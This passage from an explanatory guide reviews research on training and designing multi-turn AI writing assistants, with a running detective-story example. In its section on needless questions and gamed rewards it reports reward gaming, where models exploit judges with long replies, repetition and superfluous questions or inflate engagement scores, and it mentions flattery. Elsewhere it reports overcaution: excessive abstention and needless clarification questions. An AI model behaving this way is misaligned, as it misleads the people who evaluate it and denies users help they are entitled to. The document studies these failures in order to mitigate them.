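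Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, compare two replies to a request for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply wrote the function immediately and wrongly assumed that the user wanted common words removed. The other asked about the user's preferences. A model judge rated the immediate answer more helpful. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the first reply's function was wrong and the second reply had no code yet. The reply that asked a question scored clearly higher only when the score included simulated later turns.

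Rewarding the final result gives a useful question credit for the better answer it leads to, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from guessing. An early guess costs nothing under such a reward unless it spoils the final answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, saw this when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics and programming tasks split into pieces. They then withheld information in some of the training conversations and rewarded the model for abstaining, or replying that it couldn't answer yet. The table shows how the share of such conversations affected the model:

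| Training conversations with missing information | Score on split tasks, as a share of the score with one message | Abstained when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50%, the model often abstained even when it had everything it needed, because abstaining is easier to learn than solving the task.

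### How CollabLLM scores a reply

CollabLLM, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, estimates a reply's later effect by simulating what might happen next:

1. **Generate candidates.** A model writes several replies to the conversation so far.
2. **Simulate the future.** GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the conversation continues from each reply for up to two more exchanges (a user message and an answer). The software samples three continuations, since a user could react in different ways.
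3. **Score each continuation.** The score rewards a good result and an engaging conversation, and subtracts a cost for length.
4. **Average the scores.** The average is the reply's reward.
5. **Train the model.** Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

If h is the conversation before reply m, and f is a simulated continuation, the formulas are:

reward(m) = average over f of R(h + m + f)

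R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + E

S measures how well the final work matches a reference, such as an existing article or a correct solution. The token count covers what the user reads and writes. E is a model judge's rating of engagement from 0 to 1. In the document task, λ is 0.0001, so a 2,000-token conversation loses 0.2 points, and the penalty is capped at 1 point.

In the missing murderer example, suppose that the three continuations of reply A, which makes the widow the murderer, score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, because the user wanted the widow in only one of them. The continuations of reply B, which asks a question, score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. A averages 0.5 and B about 0.77, so training favors B, although the highest-scoring continuation came from A.

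### CollabLLM's results

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on document, coding and mathematics tasks. In the document task, a simulated user wants a document similar to a particular article that the assistant can't see, taken from the publishing site Medium. The user starts with vague requests and sometimes makes mistakes. BLEU measures how closely the word sequences in the finished document match those in the article.

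| | Untrained | Prompted to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement in the document task, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Tokens per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative improvements over the prompted model. Documents improved least, by 5%, or 1.8 BLEU points. BLEU is a poor measure of open-ended work because a better article could score badly if it used different words than the reference text. Engagement rose far more, but the training rewarded engagement directly.

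The human study is stronger evidence. 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. After at least eight exchanges, they rated the document and the interaction out of 10. 56.9% of those who used the trained assistant gave their document at least 9, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained one. People with the trained assistant also finished 10.4% faster than those with the untrained one and 15.6% faster than those with the prompted one.

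The reported 17.6% increase in satisfaction is the difference between those two shares. If each assistant had 67 users, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 1 to 34 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Participants were judging documents they had helped write, and no outside readers compared the results. One participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given it.

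### Users who don't know what they want yet

CollabLLM's simulated user has a finished article in mind from the start. But a writer who feels only that a scene is flat may have no answer yet for the assistant to uncover. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a simulated user whose wishes become more specific during the conversation. A user who wants a poem about an animal may discover that it should be a pet, and later that it should be a cat. The simulated user can't ask for a cat until the assistant has asked about one, shown one or offered enough related options.

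The reward for each reply is:

reward = newly discovered wishes − min(λ × tokens above a limit, 1)

Kim and colleagues trained models on stories, technical articles and drawings made with code. In the story task, the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 out of 100 for discovering wishes, compared with 39.0 for the same model with only a prompt. The share of detailed wishes its final stories satisfied rose less, from 30.8% to 33.7%. Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve on technical articles, partly because the trained model varied conventions it should have followed.

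Kim and colleagues, who developed DiscoverLLM, compared it with CollabLLM using a simulated user they had designed. CollabLLM scored below the base model it was trained from on both discovery and satisfaction in all three tasks, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer yet. Using their own simulated user favors DiscoverLLM, but DiscoverLLM also matched or beat the other models with CollabLLM's simulated user.

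The evidence from people is much weaker. Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of the trained assistant's users, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained assistant and 72% for the prompted one. Each assistant had 25 users, so the trained one led the untrained one by one person and the prompted one by three. Some participants found the trained assistant's options overwhelming or standardized, and one reported that it removed an idea they had only asked it to adjust.

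The method assumes that users refine their wishes but never reverse them. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal, which supports the assumption for sessions that averaged 15 minutes. Someone who works on a novel for months will probably change their mind more often.

### Found in Conversation

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues turned the gap between complete and split requests into a training method called Found in Conversation, in which the model learns from its own better performance. It has three steps:

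1. **Practice waiting.** The model trains on school mathematics problems split into pieces. The example replies wait or ask for a missing detail until the last piece arrives. The final answers are mostly correct ones that the model wrote when it got all the pieces together.
2. **Show the problem in two ways.** A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, gets all the pieces in one message and writes an answer. The student, which is the model in training, gets them one at a time, with its own earlier replies in between.
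3. **Match the probabilities.** At each token of the teacher's answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two assign to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

If p is the teacher's set of probabilities at one token, q is the student's and m is their average, the quantity to reduce is:

D = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and D is 0 when p and q are identical. Suppose the next word in the detective story must be "left" or "right". The teacher gives "left" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%, so D is about 0.10. If training raises the student's probability to 80%, D falls to about 0.01. Training on D provides feedback on every word of the answer, whereas a reward for the finished answer is a single number for the whole conversation.

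Chen and colleagues measure success by the share of the original gap that training closes:

recovery = (split score after − split score before) / (one-message score before − split score before)

| Model | One message, before → after | Split, before → after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 → 82.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 76% |
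| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 → 77.8 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 75% |

The smallest model's 100% recovery came with a 7.6-point drop on complete requests. The other changes in one-message scores were small enough to be due to chance.

The later training worked much better when the model practiced with its own replies. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6 after the first step. Later training raised that to 60.0 with prewritten replies between the pieces of information, and to 71.7 with the model's own replies. The full method also largely fixed the excessive waiting that the first step caused. The fully trained model failed to attempt an answer after getting every piece in only 3.3% of conversations, compared with 22.2% before any training. Simply telling the model to wait for all the facts had lowered its score from 44.7 to 31.3.

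The skill carried over to other subjects after a little extra training. With 96 to 201 examples of database queries, Llama 3.1 8B's score on split requests rose from 31.4 to 62.0, close to the 65.4 it originally scored when given the whole request in one message. With 45 to 67 examples of software commands, its score on split requests rose from 45.0 to 84.9. Some of the improvement came from learning the required output format, which explains why two models ended up above their original one-message scores on commands.

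All of these tasks have checkable answers, but the comparison between teacher and student doesn't need one. A builder could give the teacher all five requirements of the detective story in one message and give the student the same requirements over many turns. This would work only for requirements the builder can list beforehand, and the student would also learn any weaknesses in the teacher's writing, such as overusing certain settings.

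### Deciding which reply deserves credit

When a conversation ends well, a trainer still has to work out which replies helped. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, which is given the reference solution during training, to score each reply. The assistant wrote Python functions or designed web pages with a simulated partner in up to ten exchanges. For web pages, the partner compared each draft with a reference page hidden from the assistant and described the differences.

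After training, Llama 3.1 8B produced a page closer to the reference than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of cases, up from 33.8%. A simpler method that ranked only whole conversations reached 42.8%. The tests involved no real people, and matching a hidden page is easier to score than helping someone who has only a rough idea of the design.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) tested a different training method on three tasks its models had not trained on: travel planning, writing related-work sections for papers, and data analysis. It reports gains of 2.2 to 5.5 points out of 100 over ordinary multi-turn training, again with simulated users.

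### Do the gains carry over to people?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, including a model instructed to act like a person and another trained on real people's messages from WildChat.

The assistant trained with the role-playing model improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that model. Then 283 people worked with the assistants on blog posts, creative writing and personal statements, choosing between two replies at every exchange. They chose the assistant trained with the role-playing model over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% interval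 54.3% to 61.8%).

Training with a realistic simulated user helped most in open-ended work. On a set of real requests with checklists, the assistant trained this way met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative-writing criteria than the one trained with a role-playing model. The two assistants didn't differ significantly in mathematics or programming. Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly help.

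CollabLLM also used a role-playing model, so this result weakens but doesn't refute the case for it. Choosing the better reply at every exchange rates replies one at a time, and may undervalue a question that improves the document later. Wu and colleagues' participants instead rated the finished document and the whole interaction. The two teams also trained different models with different rewards.

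Making a simulated user less helpful doesn't necessarily make it realistic. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents trained with simulated users whose messages were missing information served such users no better than agents trained with users who told them everything.

A builder can easily check for this problem by testing the assistant with a simulated user that wasn't used in training. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the two assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing model (88.5 and 88.7) but differed by 9.6 points with the realistic one (72.9 and 82.5).

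### Needless questions and gamed rewards

Training a model to ask questions can make it ask too many. Wu and colleagues took a version of CollabLLM trained on programming and tested it on clear and ambiguous questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. At these rates, if 20 of 100 requests were ambiguous, the model would ask roughly 11 useful questions and 22 needless ones. If 50 were ambiguous, it would ask roughly 26 useful questions and 14 needless ones. The same model could therefore suit a writer with vague ideas but annoy one who gives precise instructions.

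One remedy is to penalize questions in the reward. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) does this and also accounts for the length of the final answer. The developer still has to decide how large the penalty for a question should be.

Models can also learn to exploit a weakness in the judge that scores them. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate people got higher scores from a small judge by writing very long replies, repeating recent messages and asking superfluous questions. Adding a reward based on length led the models to exploit the judge in new ways. A stronger judge was harder to exploit but cost too much to use in training.

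A high engagement score can be equally misleading. After one stage of DiscoverLLM's training, Qwen3-8B's interactivity score in the story task rose from 36.2 to 90.4, but its discovery score fell slightly, from 35.2 to 34.9. The model had learned to keep offering options instead of settling on one. A judge that rewards engagement might also reward flattery, as users' ratings did for GPT-4o.

A model could also learn to exploit the simulated user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used a model judge to check 667 answers from a simulated user for details the assistant hadn't asked for. The assistant had asked for 18% of the details specifically and 81% by topic, and the simulated user volunteered the other 1%. This is reassuring, though 31% of the answers revealed at least two hidden details at once.

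Using the same measure for training and testing makes such problems hard to see. *MindCopilot* (2026) describes training a co-writing model with one score as its only reward, then reports large gains on that score. These gains show that the model can learn to raise the score, but not that writers would find it more helpful.

### Real people and open-ended work

The main experiments differ in how closely they resemble work on a story:

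| Research | Open-ended tasks | Real people | Exchanges per training conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, CollabLLM | Documents | 201, all writing | About 5 on average |
| Kim and colleagues, DiscoverLLM | Stories, articles, drawings | 75, all writing | 5 |
| Suh and colleagues | General requests, including writing | 283, all writing | Up to 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, SWEET-RL | Web pages | None | Up to 10 |
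| Chen and colleagues, Found in Conversation | None | None | 3 to 8 |
| Li and colleagues | None | None | Up to 5 |

Only SWEET-RL trained on conversations that could last as long as the detective story's ten exchanges. CollabLLM looks two exchanges ahead, which is enough to reward a question about the murderer but not to penalize a change in chapter one that causes problems in chapter six. None of the three studies with people checked whether the assistant kept to early decisions or left approved text alone.

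A developer could train for this by adding the test's checks of the story's requirements to the reward. Like the test scripts, the training stories would need scenes that make the narrator use one hand. Otherwise, the model might learn to avoid such scenes. People should also write complete stories with the trained model before it replaces the old one.

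## Designing the product to catch and undo errors

A builder who can't retrain the model can still use the software around it to control which text enters the context window, which parts of the story the assistant may change, and when a draft replaces the saved version. The measures below follow the order of a session, from the first decision to a fresh start after the conversation has gone wrong.

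### Recording what the user has decided

When a missing detail will shape later chapters, the assistant should ask about it or state its guess. The software can then add each decision to a list that the user sees and edits beside the story:

| Entry | Status | User's words |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator is left-handed | Settled | "Make the narrator left-handed" |
| The sister stays out until chapter three | Settled | "No sister till chapter three" |
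| The first scene has fog | Rejected | "Keep the ferry, lose the fog" |
| The sister knew about the murder | Undecided | "What if she knew all along?" |

Rejected ideas belong on the list because models tend to return to them, as the tests with withdrawn proposals showed.

The software should compile the list from the user's messages alone. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) presents AC3, a method in which a second model lists what the user has asked for and compares the assistant's work with the list before the next reply. The table shows how often the assistant then answered correctly:

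| What the second model saw while making the list | Mathematics | Code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| The assistant's replies as well | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No second model | 60% | 16% | 4% |

The exact figures are unreliable because they come from single runs on small sets of difficult tasks, but the damage from seeing the replies is large. Telling the second model to ignore the replies didn't solve the problem. In the detective story, a model that reads turn 2 might wrongly list the sister's discovery of the body as one of the user's decisions.

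Users also make decisions by accepting the assistant's suggestions, and a reply like "keep the ferry" is unclear without the message it answers. For such entries, the software can quote the suggestion and ask the user to confirm it.

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) tested a visible log as part of a larger system for writing from sources. A monitoring model records the writing goal, the stages completed and a timeline of events, and reminds the main assistant of unanswered questions. A separate reviewer sees the document, the goal and the sources but not the chat, so earlier praise can't influence it.

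Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with CoWriter and another with the same underlying model in an ordinary chat beside a shared document. Eleven preferred CoWriter for future writing, and one preferred the ordinary chat. Eleven students were more willing to publish their CoWriter post under their own name, and one was more willing to publish the post written with the ordinary chat.

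The study doesn't show how much the log contributed, because the ordinary chat also lacked the reviewer and the guidance through each stage. It also didn't measure whether the posts kept to early decisions. CoWriter's log holds a general goal, so a story assistant would have to add individual requirements to its log, such as the narrator's left hand.

### Limiting each edit and showing it

For a small change such as renaming the ferry, the software can accept replacement passages instead of whole chapters and block any change to the approved opening paragraph.

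RevGuard, which Chen and colleagues built for documents in the typesetting format LaTeX, turns such limits into a contract for each edit. A model drafts the contract from the user's request, and ordinary software validates and enforces it. For the ferry's new name, the contract might contain:

- the version of the story that the assistant read
- the chapters it may change
- the maximum number of changed lines
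- the text that must survive exactly, such as the opening paragraph

The assistant prepares its edit without changing the saved story. The software compares the result with the contract, creates a preview, and saves only what was previewed. If a co-author has changed the story in the meantime, the save fails and the assistant has to work from the new version. The assistant can't loosen the contract once it has started editing.

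Chen and colleagues planted faults between editing and saving, such as the removal of a protected subsection. In the main test, 136 of 144 runs completed the requested edit and none saved a planted fault. A larger test compared contracts with simpler methods:

| Method | Tasks completed | Runs that saved a planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replacing a passage | 46 of 180 | 132 |
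| Replacing a passage, tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The second model made some contracts more accurate but didn't help complete more tasks, so a builder can start with one model and strict validation.

The 360 runs with contracts cover only 30 tasks, all small LaTeX edits with faults the researchers designed. In one run the system failed to produce a valid contract and refused to edit. This was safe, but it broke a condition the researchers had set in advance, so they call the larger test inconclusive. A contract also doesn't guarantee that an edit is right. In a later test, a model changed a phrase in a hidden comment instead of the heading the user meant, and the contract allowed it.

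The user should therefore see which words changed and be able to restore the old ones. Small edits are easier to check and undo. CoWriter made 13 revisions per session on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary chat, and each revision changed 38% fewer characters. Neither study tested whether people notice more errors when the software highlights the changes.

### Checking a draft before saving it

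The programming study described earlier tried two remedies for code that stops working: reminders of the earlier requirements, and one retry whenever a new version passed fewer tests.

Comparing only the final scores flatters both remedies for DeepSeek-V3, because its runs with a remedy happened to start about 3 points higher, before the remedy could have any effect. The drop from the first turn to the eighth is a fairer measure. These drops, in percentage points, come from the pass rates that Ma and colleagues report:

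| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 44.5 |
| Reminders | 11.1 | 40.3 |
| Tests and one retry | 3.2 | 28.8 |
| Both | 3.5 | 33.8 |

Reminders barely helped, while testing prevented most of DeepSeek-V3's loss and about a third of Llama's. The extra work was modest, since a new version failed the comparison about once per conversation with DeepSeek-V3 and 2.3 times with Llama.

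A story doesn't come with tests, but the software can run the code that checks the opening paragraph and the ferry's name after every draft. If either check fails, the software can keep the old version and have the assistant retry once before involving the user.

A model judge can look for the other failures, but its warnings shouldn't block a draft automatically. Suppose it checks five requirements in each of a story's ten drafts, and one of the 50 checks concerns a real failure. A judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound passages would produce about 0.8 correct warnings and 2.5 false ones. About three in four warnings would be false, so the user would soon stop reading them. The warnings would be more useful if a second model checked them or if they included the suspicious passage.

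### Recaps and temperature

If the assistant has already lost track of the requirements, the simplest remedy is to repeat them. Laban and Hayashi tested this in 2025 on programming, database, software-command and mathematics tasks:

| How the model got the requirements | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| List in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
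| In pieces, repeating everything so far each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with one recap at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The final recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's performance loss, and the running recaps recovered about a fifth. Software can't schedule a final recap in real work because nobody knows which turn will be the last.

The final recap contains the same information as the list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the recap followed the old conversation. The old conversation therefore seems to cause much of the harm, which is a good reason to start a new one.

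Lowering the temperature didn't solve the problem either. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it got the whole request at once, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 when it got the request in pieces, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Newer models lose less performance over several turns, so all of these figures are probably out of date as measures of how large the problem is.

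### Starting again without losing good work

Laban and Hayashi advise users of a confused assistant to ask it to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and take the answer to a new conversation. The AC3 results suggest a risk in this, because the model writing the summary can see its own mistakes. On complete sets of 107 database tasks and 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.4 mini did worse with faithful summaries of the conversation than with the conversation itself:

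| What the model had before its next answer | Database queries | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1% | 83.0% |
| Faithful summaries | 47.7% to 53.3% | 79.0% to 80.0% |
| A new start with AC3 | 75.7% | 92.0% |

None of the 340 summaries examined identified an error by the assistant. Even an accurate summary can carry a mistake, such as the unnamed woman with the spare key, into the new conversation.

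AC3's advantage depends on the user's messages containing everything the task requires. In a telephone-support test, the results of earlier checks appeared only in the assistant's messages. Deleting those messages reduced success to zero. AC3 succeeded in 58% to 72% of cases, compared with 68% to 79% for the full conversation. In real chats, one model judge usually preferred AC3's replies to those written with the full conversation or with the assistant's messages deleted, but in a further check, three other judges preferred the replies written with those messages deleted.

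A story needs material from both partners, since most of the prose is in the assistant's replies. AC3 rarely keeps the original wording when it restates earlier work, which would ruin a finished chapter. A story product should instead copy the saved chapters exactly, add the list of settled and rejected ideas, and leave out the old discussion.

Branching can avoid some restarts. The user copies the conversation at a chosen turn, tries an idea such as "what if the sister knew all along?" in the copy, and returns to the original if the idea fails. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested this in 30 programming scenarios with deliberately distracting context. Branching cut context by 58.1% but improved the replies by only 2.5%.

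Restarting discards correct interpretations along with wrong ones. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes repairing individual entries in the assistant's record instead. Its method, Loci, estimates how likely each entry is to have ruled out what the user wants.

Suppose the story has five suspects, and the assistant's record contains two entries about the murderer: "works on the ferry" and "was aboard that night". Only the captain fits both, so the assistant proposes the captain and the user rejects the idea. Of the other four suspects, the widow, her brother and a lawyer were aboard but don't work on the ferry, while the cook works there but was ashore. If exactly one entry is wrong and the four are equally likely, then:

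- the chance that "works on the ferry" is wrong is 3/4
- the chance that "was aboard that night" is wrong is 1/4

Loci removes an entry if this probability is very high, asks the user about it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise keeps it. Here it would probably ask whether the murderer works on the ferry. In free-form conversations on four subjects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional exchanges than the best alternative to reach the right answer after a failure. But the method needs a complete list of possible answers, so it could suit choosing a murderer but not working out why a chapter feels flat. The experiments also assumed that checking an entry always gives the right result.

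### When the assistant searches documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the best passages to the context window. A story assistant might search ferry timetables or its own earlier chapters. A recap then changes what the software searches for as well as what the model reads.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a study from September 2026, tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 questions, each asked once in full and once in pieces. One question was when the *Real Housewives* series set in the largest city of a radio station's home state began. In the split version, the user first asked when "a certain series" started, and the search returned a result about a temple at Sun Moon Lake. After the next clue, the assistant gave the start date of the New York series instead of the Atlanta one.

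Splitting the questions lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average when the search used all of the user's messages. The study separates two sources of loss:

- **Lost in translation.** Rewording a question as a set of clues changes which passages the search finds, even if all the clues arrive together.
- **Lost in conversation.** The search finds the right passages over several turns, but the model fails to combine them. When both versions had found every necessary passage, the split version still scored 62.1 out of 100, compared with 73.7.

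A final recap helped some search methods far more than others:

| Search method | Points lost through rewording | Share of the total loss recovered by a recap |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG, LightRAG, ToG-2 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 92% to 123% |
| BM25, dense search, RAPTOR, HippoRAG2 | 7.1 to 11.7 | 7% to 39% |

The methods in the first row begin by extracting names or keywords from the question, so its exact wording matters less. The others match the question's text more directly, so a recap made of awkward fragments is still a poor search query for them. The recap figures come from three of the ten models. A builder should therefore check which passages the search returns after a recap, and consider having a model rewrite the request as a clear question before searching.

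### The measures in the detective story

| Failure | Best measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sister finds the body in turn 2 | The assistant states its guess | The user overlooks the statement |
| An unnamed woman replaces her in turn 6 | A fresh draft of chapter one from the list of decisions | The new draft invents a similar character |
| The assistant praises a weak chapter in turn 11 | A reviewer that sees only the chapter and the requirements | The reviewer is too generous as well |
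| The narrator fires with the right hand in turn 14 | A check of each draft against the list | The judge misses the passage |
| The opening paragraph changes in turn 15 | A lock on the approved text | The user never marked the text as finished |
| The widow's new alibi clears her in turn 17 | A check of the timeline before saving | The contradiction depends on an unlisted fact |
| A suspect boards a ferry after the last departure | A search of earlier chapters | The search returns the wrong passage |

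None of the measures in the table would detect that hundreds of other writers also got a ferry in fog, so the builder has to look for that repetition across users.

### What the measures cost

Every question or confirmation interrupts the user, but this needn't make the work more tiring. CoWriter sent 25 messages per session, compared with 16 from the ordinary chat, but used 27% fewer words in total. Nine of the 14 participants found CoWriter less demanding, and three found it more demanding. However, the participants were writing factual blog posts, and Amar and colleagues warn that creative writers may want less guidance.

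A wrong entry in the record can do more harm than a missing one. If the software lists a left-handed narrator as right-handed, it will reject every correct draft and prompt the assistant to introduce the error. When the software adds an entry, it should show the entry to the user with a button to correct it.

If the software treats every passing idea as a requirement, its checks may also reject an unplanned turn that would have improved the plot. The software should enforce only settled decisions and let the user turn off the checks in a separate branch. It can then check anything the user brings back from the branch as usual.

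A product can appear safer merely because it makes the user check for errors. Someone who must approve 40 highlighted changes after each reply will probably miss some. The software should use code to resolve what it can, group related changes, and reserve the user's attention for decisions about the story.

### Choosing measures for each error

The builder can choose a measure by asking whether the user is likely to see the error immediately, and how much work it would take to undo later:

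| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to see** | Let the assistant proceed and offer an undo button, as with a dull description of the ferry | Ask first, as with the murderer's identity before three chapters depend on it |
| **Hard to see** | Check the draft and highlight the problem, as with the revolver in the wrong hand | Block the change until it passes a check, as with an edit that would overwrite a co-author's revision |

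An error can become harder to undo as the story develops. Correcting a mistake about the narrator's hand takes one sentence in turn 14, but by turn 20 the solution to the murder may depend on it. An undo button can restore the old text but not the hours spent building on the mistake, so checks should run on each new draft, not just the finished story.

The builder can also save earlier versions so that users can recover overwritten text, and highlight changes so that they notice edits the AI didn't mention. Neither requires the user to answer a question, so the builder should add both before any measure that interrupts the writing.
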